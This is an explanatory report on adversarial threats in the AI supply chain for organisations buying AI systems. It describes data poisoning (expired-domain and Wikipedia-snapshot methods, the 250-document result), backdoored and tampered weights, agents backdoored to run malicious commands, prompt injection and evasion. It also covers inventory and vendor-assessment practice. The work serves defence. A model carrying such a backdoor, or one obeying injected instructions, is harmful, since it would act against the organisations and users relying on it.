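# Adversarial machine learning threats in the AI supply chain and how to assess them when sourcing AI

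## The AI supply chain and the attacks that can enter it

An AI system that an organisation buys or downloads is rarely the work of a single maker. The AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, hardware and services that go into such a system, and the organisations that provide them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how people train, package or use machine learning systems, and of defences against those attacks. An attack can enter the supply chain wherever someone in the chain, or an intruder, can change a component before it reaches the buyer.

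Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, gave an early definition of the chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware that a developer needs to produce a model. This leaves out deployment, so it is too narrow for buyers today, who depend on much that comes after the model is finished. His contrast with ordinary software has held up better. Every software project has developer tools and libraries, but the data pipeline and specialised hardware are specific to machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the attacks.

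### One model, from raw data to daily use

Suppose a contractor offers to build an insurer a system that reads claims letters and drafts replies, using a freely available language model. The supply chain starts with data handled by people the insurer will never deal with. The model's developer gathers text from the web, partly through crawling services and dataset publishers, and nobody controls all of it. A published dataset is often a list of links to other people's servers. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content behind the old links. Poisoning web-scale data is "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on hidden backdoors.

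Bad data can also remain in a dataset for a long time even if no attacker put it there. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the case of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. By then, developers had derived so many image generators from the data that nobody could list them all.

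The developer then trains the model, using a program that adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit the data. Weights are the internal numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The long first round of training, on bulk data, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning follows, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The developer fine-tunes the raw model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often with example answers and rankings from many human contributors. In the insurer's case, a second firm, say a start-up that specialises in insurance, fine-tunes the model again on its own documents. Its version is called a derivative, which means a model made from another model.

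Developers publish models either as open weights or as a hosted service. Others can download an open-weight model, usually from a model hub (a website such as Hugging Face where people publish models and datasets), and run it themselves. A hosted model stays on the vendor's servers, and the buyer uses it through an interface. The buyer therefore has no file to inspect, and the vendor can replace the model without asking. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, application builders have complained that this happened with GPT-4. Its behaviour changed, and they had no earlier version to go back to.

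Open weights go through more hands, as volunteers and companies merge models, compress them and convert them to other file formats. One common conversion is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a model appeared benign at full precision and became harmful once quantised, so test results for the original may not apply to the converted file. The name on the final download may also hide most of this history. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can obscure a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherited from them.

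Last, the contractor integrates the model by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the insurer's document store, and perhaps turning it into an agent, a program that lets the model take actions with software tools. All of this depends on other people's code. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical stack of 48 open-source projects covering every stage from data to serving, and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. In daily use, the system reads letters from strangers, and its logs may be added to later training data.

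Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced one real model through the later part of this path. The model is a small sentiment classifier on Hugging Face with more than 655,000 downloads, and a public security database flags it because its file format can run arbitrary code. They found references to it in 449 code repositories. Other developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it and deployed it in 82 public applications, and five repositories included it in software packaged for production. They call the model "vulnerable", which does not imply that anyone planted anything in it, but any problem in such a file can spread when others reuse it.

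### What attackers want, and the access they need

Security specialists sort attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on confidentiality (NIST's term is "privacy compromise") extracts restricted information about the training data, the weights, or the documents and instructions the model handles. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which a user tries to get around the owner's restrictions.

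The kinds of access in the taxonomy matter more to a buyer than the attacker's aims, because the access an attack requires shows who in the supply chain could carry it out.

| Aim | Access before delivery | Access after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Part of the training data, the weights, or the source code of the training software | The inputs, or documents and web pages that the system reads |
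| Availability | Part of the training data, or the weights | Ordinary queries that consume excessive computation, or documents that the system reads |
| Confidentiality | Training data or weights, to plant a backdoor that leaks information | Ordinary queries, or documents that the system reads |

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training data so that a developer who unknowingly trains on it produces a model that misbehaves. Standard performance measures will usually reveal an attack meant to reduce accuracy in general, but probably not one meant to cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs.

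In model tampering, the attacker directly changes a model's weights, structure or accompanying files rather than its data. This requires control of the model. NIST calls changes to the model "model poisoning".

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, pattern or situation. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning or tampering. The trigger must still reach the model in use, so knowing who can write to the system's inputs helps a buyer assess the exposure. This does not help if the attacker chose a trigger that occurs in normal use, because the attacker then does not need to supply it.

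In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and manipulates its input, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have made road-sign classifiers fail by putting a few black and white stickers on signs. The attacker has to search for a pattern that fools the model, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses the pattern in advance.

Extraction means querying a model to recover what its owner meant to keep private. The target may be the model itself (its architecture or weights) or its training data.

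Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. An attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model may follow them instead of the owner's. The attacker can be a user who enters the instructions directly, or a third party who does so indirectly, for instance in a claims letter to the insurer.

Evasion, extraction and prompt injection can work without anyone tampering with the supply chain. They still belong in a sourcing decision because an organization that acquires a model also acquires its susceptibility to these attacks.

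### Hostile code, hostile behaviour and exposed data

Once a bad component reaches the buyer, it can run hostile code on the buyer's machine, make the model behave wrongly, or expose data.

Attackers can insert ordinary malicious code into the AI supply chain without using machine learning. Many developers save models in Pickle, a Python format whose files can contain code that runs on loading, and researchers have found malicious Pickle files on model hubs. Attackers can also compromise the software around a model without touching its weights. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, in early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. The release sent cloud credentials and other secrets to the attackers.

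Backdoored weights are only numbers, with no malicious code among them, and the computer does the same arithmetic with them as with clean weights. They cause harm through the model's output. For example, the model might recommend paying a fraudulent claim whenever a certain phrase appears.

Either can cause data to leak. Data can also leak without tampering, when a model repeats part of its training data or when a vendor stores customers' prompts and fails to protect them.

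A check for one of these harms reveals little about the others because each check examines a different object. A malware scanner searches a file for instructions, so it misses poisoned weights, which are not instructions. An accuracy test grades only the model's answers, so a file that copied the buyer's passwords while loading can still get full marks. Comparing the weights with the official release can also miss an attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a benign model, leaves its weights intact, pairs it with a modified wrapper (the code that passes inputs to the model and outputs back) and uploads the bundle again. The system then misbehaves even though its weights match the release. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly separates its 22 supply-chain threats, with groups for file formats,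 model manipulation, compromised distribution and run-time behaviour.

Now that models can act as agents, a model's bad behaviour can include running malicious code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, showed how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to malicious commands running on the user's machine. Editing as few as six of a model's neurons was enough to plant such a backdoor, according to *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026). A file scan at delivery cannot detect the malicious command because the agent has not yet written it.

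Public warnings also do not keep bad files out of software projects. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the 16,977 models flagged by the security database, or 22.1%, in the code of at least one public project. They saw no step in the recurring code patterns around these models that verified a model's origin or cleaned the model before use. The figure could overstate real exposure, because a model's name in a repository does not prove that anyone ran it, or understate it, because the researchers could not examine private code.

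### BadNets and the limits of validation

The first known case of poisoning, against software that detected computer worms, dates from 2006. The worry about models that arrive with a hidden second function goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). Their paper, *BadNets*, describes a user who lacks the resources to train a neural network and sends the job to an outside trainer. The user specifies the network's structure, gets the weights back, and measures accuracy on validation data that the trainer has never seen. If the accuracy meets a target the user has set, the user accepts the model. A dishonest trainer wants to meet that target and also make the network give a wrong answer on any input that carries a trigger. The accuracy check cannot catch this because the user's validation data does not contain the trigger.

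The main experiment used a dataset of 8,612 images with US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues copied training images, added a sticker to the sign in each copy, relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits, and trained a standard detection network on the originals and copies together. They did this for three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

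| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user who required, say, 85% overall accuracy would have accepted all four networks. The bomb-sticker network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, but a user could notice this only by comparing it with an honest network, and a user who had one would not have needed the trainer. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though they tested only one photograph.

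They then tested whether the backdoor would survive if an innocent user retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs, compared with 72.7% for one built from a clean network. With the sticker present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean version, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. The paper's headline drop of 25% comes from a variant in which the researchers amplified the backdoor, which also reduced accuracy on clean signs. These were small image classifiers, but Vassilev and colleagues cite later work in which backdoors in generative models survived both fine-tuning and safety training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) includes inherited backdoors among three ways to compromise an agent. An attacker can supply poisoned examples for fine-tuning, release a base model that already contains the backdoor, or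 tamper with the environment in which the developer records the agent's practice runs.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models in 2017. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, was a wiki page that listed 39 models. Many entries gave a hash, a short fingerprint that a downloader can recompute to check that a file has not changed, but 22 of the linked pages gave none. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash.

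### Why nobody can review weights like source code

A company worried about an ordinary program can ask for the source code and pay someone to review it. The reviewer may miss things, but the code is written in a language people can read. Cesarano and Monperrus base their account of the AI supply chain on the difference between symbolic and trained artefacts. Symbolic artefacts include training scripts, standing instructions and configuration files, and a reviewer can work out what they do by inspecting them. Model weights are trained artefacts, produced from data by an optimisation procedure with a good deal of randomness, and inspecting them does not reveal how the model will behave.

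Rebuilding from source and comparing the result with the delivered file, the usual alternative to reading a program's code, also fails for models because two training runs on the same data do not normally give identical weights. A matching hash therefore shows that the buyer has the file the publisher released, but not how the publisher made it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly conclude that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in open-weight models in the way they can often audit open-source software. Researchers who study the internal workings of models are trying to change this, and NIST lists their methods among the proposed ways of finding backdoors. In the meantime, NIST advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled outputs can do less harm.

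## Listing what is being acquired and which threats apply

Before choosing any checks, a buyer needs an inventory that gives each component's supplier, exact version, parent models, training datasets and update route (who can change the component after delivery, and how). The update route is easy to leave out, but without it the buyer cannot tell whether the system tested in March is still the one running in June.

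The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to identify the manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors in their AI supply chains, as well as their direct suppliers. Many organisations are probably far from doing this. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), includes a survey in which 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the percentage is a rough indication at best.

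The Oxford report is more useful for identifying less obvious components. It divides the chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the AI core (data, algorithms and models), deployment, and integration with users and other software. It also lists "grey zones" where control is split or unclear. A purchasing team could easily miss several of these, such as outside firms that label training data, synthetic data generated by another model, plugins that an agent loads, build tools that fetch updates automatically, and AI tools that staff use without approval.

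### What an AI bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and their origins. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AIBOM in May 2026. The fields are in seven groups, which cover the document itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance.

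The model fields include a name, identifier, version, producer, licence and hash. A model can have several producers, so a complete record would name both the company that pretrained it and the one that fine-tuned it. A separate field names the AIBOM's author, whom a buyer should compare with the component's producer. If a reseller compiled the AIBOM from a public web page, it contains no more information than the page did. Lineage, meaning the models from which this one descends, has no field of its own and shares the description field with capabilities and known limitations, so an author can easily leave it out.

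*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely used formats, CycloneDX from the software security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model" with an attached model card, a structured description of the model's purpose, training and limits. Datasets are components of type "data", according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for an AIBOM checker. SPDX 3.0 treats models and datasets as separate packages and connects them with typed relationships, such as one for a model trained on a dataset. A buyer can work with either format, but getting someone to fill in the fields is harder than choosing between them.

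### How complete the records are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores each record it produces out of 100, mostly by the share of fields that have content. The mean score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Every record had a name and version, but only 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text.

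The generator probably causes some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 records had an entry for intended use, a standard topic in model cards, so the tool may be failing to extract it. Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction logic may affect which fields appear. Their figures are therefore best read as what a buyer would get from running the tool, which may be less than publishers wrote. The score is also a poor guide to security. None of the fields in the published results identifies a parent model, and many of the top-scoring records belong to redistributed or quantised copies.

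Parentage is also poorly documented on the hub. *modelDNA* (2026) cites earlier work in which more than 60% of Hugging Face models had no documented parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that publishers had left more than half of the fields for licence and derivation method empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The new chains depend on predicted labels, so a buyer can use them to decide what to ask a model's publisher, but not to confirm the model's parentage.

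A person reading the model card can recover some of the information missing from the structured fields. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple way to identify a derivative's base model, which was to pick the first model name in the card's text. On 2,055 derivatives with known base models, this was right in 54.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for a method that learned from the network of links between models.

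### Why ordinary dependency tracking fails

In ordinary software, each package comes with a file that lists the other packages it needs and the acceptable versions. A package manager reads these files, fetches the packages and records exactly what it installed. If someone later finds a flaw in one package, developers can search the records to find which programs contain that package.

Model hubs rely on publishers to enter a model's parents by hand, and publishers can leave them out. Even a diligent publisher has to describe more than a list of packages, because models derive from one another in different ways. Fine-tuning and quantisation each start from one model. Merging combines the weights of several, and the result can inherit a problem from any of them. If a model has four parents and each parent has two of its own, the buyer has twelve ancestors to investigate. In distillation, a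 developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student depends on the teacher although it contains none of the teacher's weights.

Because repeating a training run gives different weights, nobody can reliably reconstruct an undocumented step afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a model was made. They also describe dependencies that no package manager tracks. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to modify a model, works properly only with the exact version of the model it was trained on. An embedding model turns text into numbers so that software can find similar passages, and a search index works only with the embedding model that built it. If someone updates the embedding model but not the index, the system keeps running but retrieves worse documents.

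Cesarano and Monperrus object that AIBOMs describe items individually rather than joining them into a full dependency graph. This is a little too harsh, because the formats can express links between items. But somebody has to know about a link and be willing to disclose it, and suppliers may have commercial or legal reasons not to.

Software can also estimate a model's parents from its weights. *modelDNA* describes such a tool and cites at least ten papers in which traces of ancestry survived steps such as fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Its designers worried more about wrongly reporting a relationship than about missing one, so the lack of a match does not prove that a model has no undisclosed parent.

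### The joint guidance and its questions

Once the inventory exists, the buyer has to work out which threats apply to each item. The Australian guidance is a reasonable starting point. The agency first published it in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main additions, listed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), concern revising risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing model performance. The guidance divides components into five groups and attaches a key question to each threat. This section paraphrases those questions.

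| Component group | Threat | Key question |
|---|---|---|
| AI data | Low-quality or biased data | Where does the training data come from, and what keeps it accurate and unbiased? |
| AI data | Data poisoning | How do you know that nobody has tampered with the data? |
| AI data | Exposure of training data | How do you limit the harm if the data gets out? |
| Machine learning models | Malicious code in a saved model | How do you check that the saved model is safe? |
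| Machine learning models | Model poisoning | How do you know that nobody has maliciously changed the model? |
| Machine learning models | Malware hidden in the weights or metadata | How do you rule this out? |
| Machine learning models | Evasion | How does the design cope with unusual inputs? |
| AI software | Vulnerable libraries and tools | How do you stop dependencies from adding weaknesses? |
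| Infrastructure and hardware | More points of attack | How do you keep them to a minimum? |
| Third-party services | A provider's poor security | How do you avoid the resulting risk? |

These questions are a good way to open a conversation with a vendor, but a vendor could answer all of them by saying it has a process. The agencies do not say what would count as an adequate answer. They recommend "trusted and reputable" providers without defining either word, and automated tests for poisoned data without naming a test or an acceptable error rate. They leave each organisation to set its own priorities. The questions are also the same for every sourcing arrangement, although a buyer of a hosted model has no saved file to check and can only ask what the vendor did.

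The lack of detail partly reflects the state of the field. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and closely analysed a sample of 753 posts. They found 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, but problems with models and data often had no concrete fix.

The questions are harder to evade if the buyer ties each one to a line in the inventory. For example, the buyer could ask where and when the vendor obtained a particular fine-tuning dataset, and who has been able to edit the vendor's copy since then, instead of asking how the vendor prevents data poisoning.

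### Who could attack at each stage

The next table lists the threats that matter most at each stage of the supply chain. It draws on the joint guidance, the attack paths in the Oxford report and the NIST taxonomy.

| Stage | Threat | Who could attack | Access needed | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data poisoning | Owners of crawled websites, data labellers | Ability to change part of the data | The dataset if it is available, otherwise the developer's description |
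| Pretraining | Backdoor | Developer's staff, or an intruder | Training data, training code or weights | Open weights and their outputs, or only the outputs of a hosted model |
| Fine-tuning | Backdoor | The firm doing the work, or its data suppliers | Fine-tuning data or weights | Data and training records, if the firm shares them |
| Merging or conversion | Model tampering | Anyone who republishes the model | A copy of the weights | The new file and, if available, its parents |
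| Publication | Malicious code in the model file | Any uploader, or a thief of the publisher's account | Permission to upload | The file, before loading it |
| Integration | Compromised software package | A package's maintainer, or an intruder | Permission to publish a release | Package list, versions and open-source code |
| Integration | Connector that copies or alters data | The connector's author | Code through which requests pass | The connector's code and network traffic |
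| Hosting | Exposure of prompts and documents | Vendor's staff, or an intruder | The vendor's stored data | The vendor's evidence and contract terms |
| Daily use | Prompt injection | Users and authors of documents | Ability to put text before the model | Input routes and the results of tests |
| Daily use | Evasion or extraction | Users | Ordinary inputs or queries | The results of tests |

An attacker needs no special access at several of these stages, since anyone can put up a web page, upload a model or send in a letter. An attack during pretraining usually requires an insider or a break-in, unless it comes through the data, but the buyer can do less to detect it.

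The order of the stages affects when to test. The Oxford report describes an attacker who poisons a model during fine-tuning, after it may already have passed its security checks. A clean test report for the base model does not cover later changes, so the buyer should ask which exact version the tester examined.

### Five ways of sourcing the same system

The buyer also has some choice over which rows of the table apply. The insurer from the previous section could obtain the language model for its claims assistant in five ways.

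| Arrangement | Threats it adds | Threats it removes or reduces | What the inventory can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Exposure of prompts at the vendor, unannounced changes to the model | Malicious model files on the buyer's machines, tampering by uploaders | The vendor, the model's name, perhaps a version |
| Maker's official open weights | Hostile files and serving software on the buyer's machines, attackers who practise on the same weights | The vendor's access to prompts, unannounced changes | The exact files and whatever the maker discloses about the data |
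| Community derivative | Tampering by anyone who modified or republished the model | None, compared with official weights | The exact file and its documented ancestors |
| Model fine-tuned by a contractor | Poisoning or tampering at the contractor, exposure of data sent for training | Anonymous modifiers, if the contractor starts from official weights | The last training step in full, if the contractor cooperates |
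| In-house training | Mistakes or sabotage by the buyer's own staff, compromised training software | An outside model maker, but only if training starts from nothing | Nearly everything except the full history of outside data |

Prompt injection and evasion remain threats under all five arrangements, and so does data poisoning unless the buyer controls all the training data. The hosted model has the shortest inventory because the buyer cannot see most of its components, but its vendor may have used the same web data and open-source packages as everyone else.

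These arrangements can also be combined. A contractor may start from a community derivative, and then the insurer faces the threats of both. "In-house training" usually means fine-tuning somebody else's weights, because few organisations pretrain their own models. The insurer would then control the last step but depend on the original maker for the rest.

### A worked inventory

Suppose the contractor offers the insurer a document assistant that runs on the insurer's own servers, and describes the model as "an open 8-billion-parameter model, compressed for speed". Real descriptions often have similar gaps.

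The insurer starts with the file that the contractor will install, because different files can share a model name. The file came from a volunteer's account on a model hub and is labelled on its card as a quantised copy of a start-up's insurance model. The start-up lists one parent in the structured base-model field on its page, an official open-weight model. That model's maker trained it from scratch, so this branch of the search ends there. Further down the page, the start-up mentions that it also merged in a "legal writing" model. The insurer looks for that model and finds that its author has deleted it.

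| Component | Supplier and version | Parents or data | Update route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised model file | Volunteer's hub account, revision recorded | Start-up's insurance model | Contractor downloads a new file | Parent's revision and conversion settings unknown |
| Insurance model | Start-up, version 2 | Official model, legal-writing model, "claims documents" | Start-up replaces files on the hub | Fine-tuning data undisclosed |
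| Legal-writing model | Unknown author, page deleted | Unknown | None | Origin, data and weights all missing |
| Official model | Original maker, version 1.0 | Trained from scratch on "public web text" | New release by the maker | No list of datasets |
| Embedding model and search index | Open-source project, contractor | Insurer's documents | Contractor rebuilds the index | Index does not record the embedding model's version |
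| Serving software | Several open-source projects | Packages listed in an SBOM | Automatic installation | Versions not fixed |
| Standing instructions | Contractor | Written for this model | Contractor edits them remotely | No record of changes |
| Incoming letters | Members of the public | Not applicable | New letters every day | Senders not verified |

The contractor's one-line description did not show that the volunteer, the start-up and the unknown author, as well as the official maker, could each have planted a backdoor. The insurer can avoid relying on the volunteer by asking the contractor to do its own quantisation of the start-up's original file and record the settings. It can ask the start-up for its training records and a saved copy of the legal-writing model. If the start-up has no copy, the insurer could ask for a version built without the merge. If neither is available, it should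 record the origin of that part of the model as "unknown" and take this into account when assessing the whole model.

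## Assessing training data for poisoning

The biggest gaps in the insurer's inventory concerned training data. The official model's maker disclosed only "public web text", and the start-up fine-tuned on "claims documents" without saying where it got them. How serious these gaps are depends on how many poisoned examples it takes to change a model and whether anyone could have found them.

### How altered examples change a model

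Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples and does not distinguish planted examples from legitimate ones. Suppose a rare phrase always comes before a certain kind of answer in the training data. Every example with the phrase pushes the weights in the same direction, and the other examples do little to reverse this because they never contain the phrase. This helps explain how a few documents can affect a model trained on billions of others.

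The effect of poisoning depends on what the attacker plants. If a large enough share of the text is bad, the model gets worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their results roughly fit Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. C and a are fitted constants that changed with the model's size and the length of training. The poisoned shares were larger than those in most backdoor research, and the damage was visible in perplexity, an ordinary measure of quality.

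An attacker can also bias a model on one subject. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models to classify computer security alerts as benign or malicious. Their clean dataset had 1,000 alerts, 850 of them benign. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign.

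| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: overall accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: Alice's malicious alerts missed | Qwen3 4B: overall accuracy | Qwen3 4B: Alice's malicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

A security team that compared the poisoned Llama model only with the original would see accuracy rise from 18% to 83% and might well adopt it, because the overall score would not show that it failed completely on the alerts the attack targeted. The experiment is weaker evidence of a targeted bias than it looks, because the poisoned models may have learned to dismiss nearly every alert. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how often these models missed malicious alerts from other users, and a program that called every alert benign would have scored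 about 85% on the clean dataset.

A backdoored model has to behave well whenever the trigger is absent, and clean training examples help the attacker achieve this. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model 161 times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned conversations. When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved on ordinary requests, which would make them easier to catch. A large amount of clean data can therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without preventing it.

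### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get bad data into one. They studied ten image datasets that publishers distribute as lists of links. An attacker can buy a listed domain once its registration expires and change the content at its links. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the data see different content.

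At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for less than $60 a year. To test whether poisoning such a small share can affect a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. When they instead tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

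They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads they could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues' second method needs only a few minutes of access. Wikipedia's volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly, but many developers train on official snapshots rather than on the live site. When they examined the snapshot process, it copied English Wikipedia's articles twice a month in a predictable order. Someone who edited an article just before it was copied could get the edit into the snapshot, where it would stay even after a volunteer corrected the live page.

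The prices are out of date, and some of the weaknesses have been fixed. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended integrity checks, and the researchers supplied patches for the most popular download tool. They also notified Wikipedia about the snapshots. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no content hashes when the researchers updated the paper. Because there has been no general fix, a buyer needs to ask which dataset was used and when it was downloaded.

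### Comments, contractors, feedback and synthetic data

More recently, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page that the attacker neither owns nor edits would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the remaining filters.

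0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 random pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to try only about 6,300. These estimates are based on one openly documented set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that a scan of their pages does not show.

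To succeed, an attacker must get text into the training data and have its effect survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the individual weights), preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean instructions, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

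People with legitimate access can poison data more easily. Developers often collect fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could bribe one or become one. A contractor's own screening report offers no protection if the contractor is the attacker. The firm that trains the model has even more freedom. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to keep the poisoned share small to avoid alerting the model's builder, whereas a malicious builder can poison all of the data.

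If a developer trains on user ratings or conversation logs, anyone with an account can also try to poison the training data. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning the human preference ratings that developers use to shape a model's answers.

Synthetic data, which another model writes or rewrites, can still carry poison from its sources. When Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting, it removed the useful signal from crude poison such as nonsense strings, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived in a meaningful form. A buyer should therefore ask for the sources behind a synthetic dataset as well as the name of the model that wrote it.

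### The 250-document result

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models would then be hard to poison, because they are trained on so much data. For example, 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset is 260 million tokens (words or fragments of words). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

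The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran the training three times with each number.

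The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model works out as follows:

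250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text did not protect it from the poisoning.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training from a published intermediate version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model then received fewer separate adjustments.

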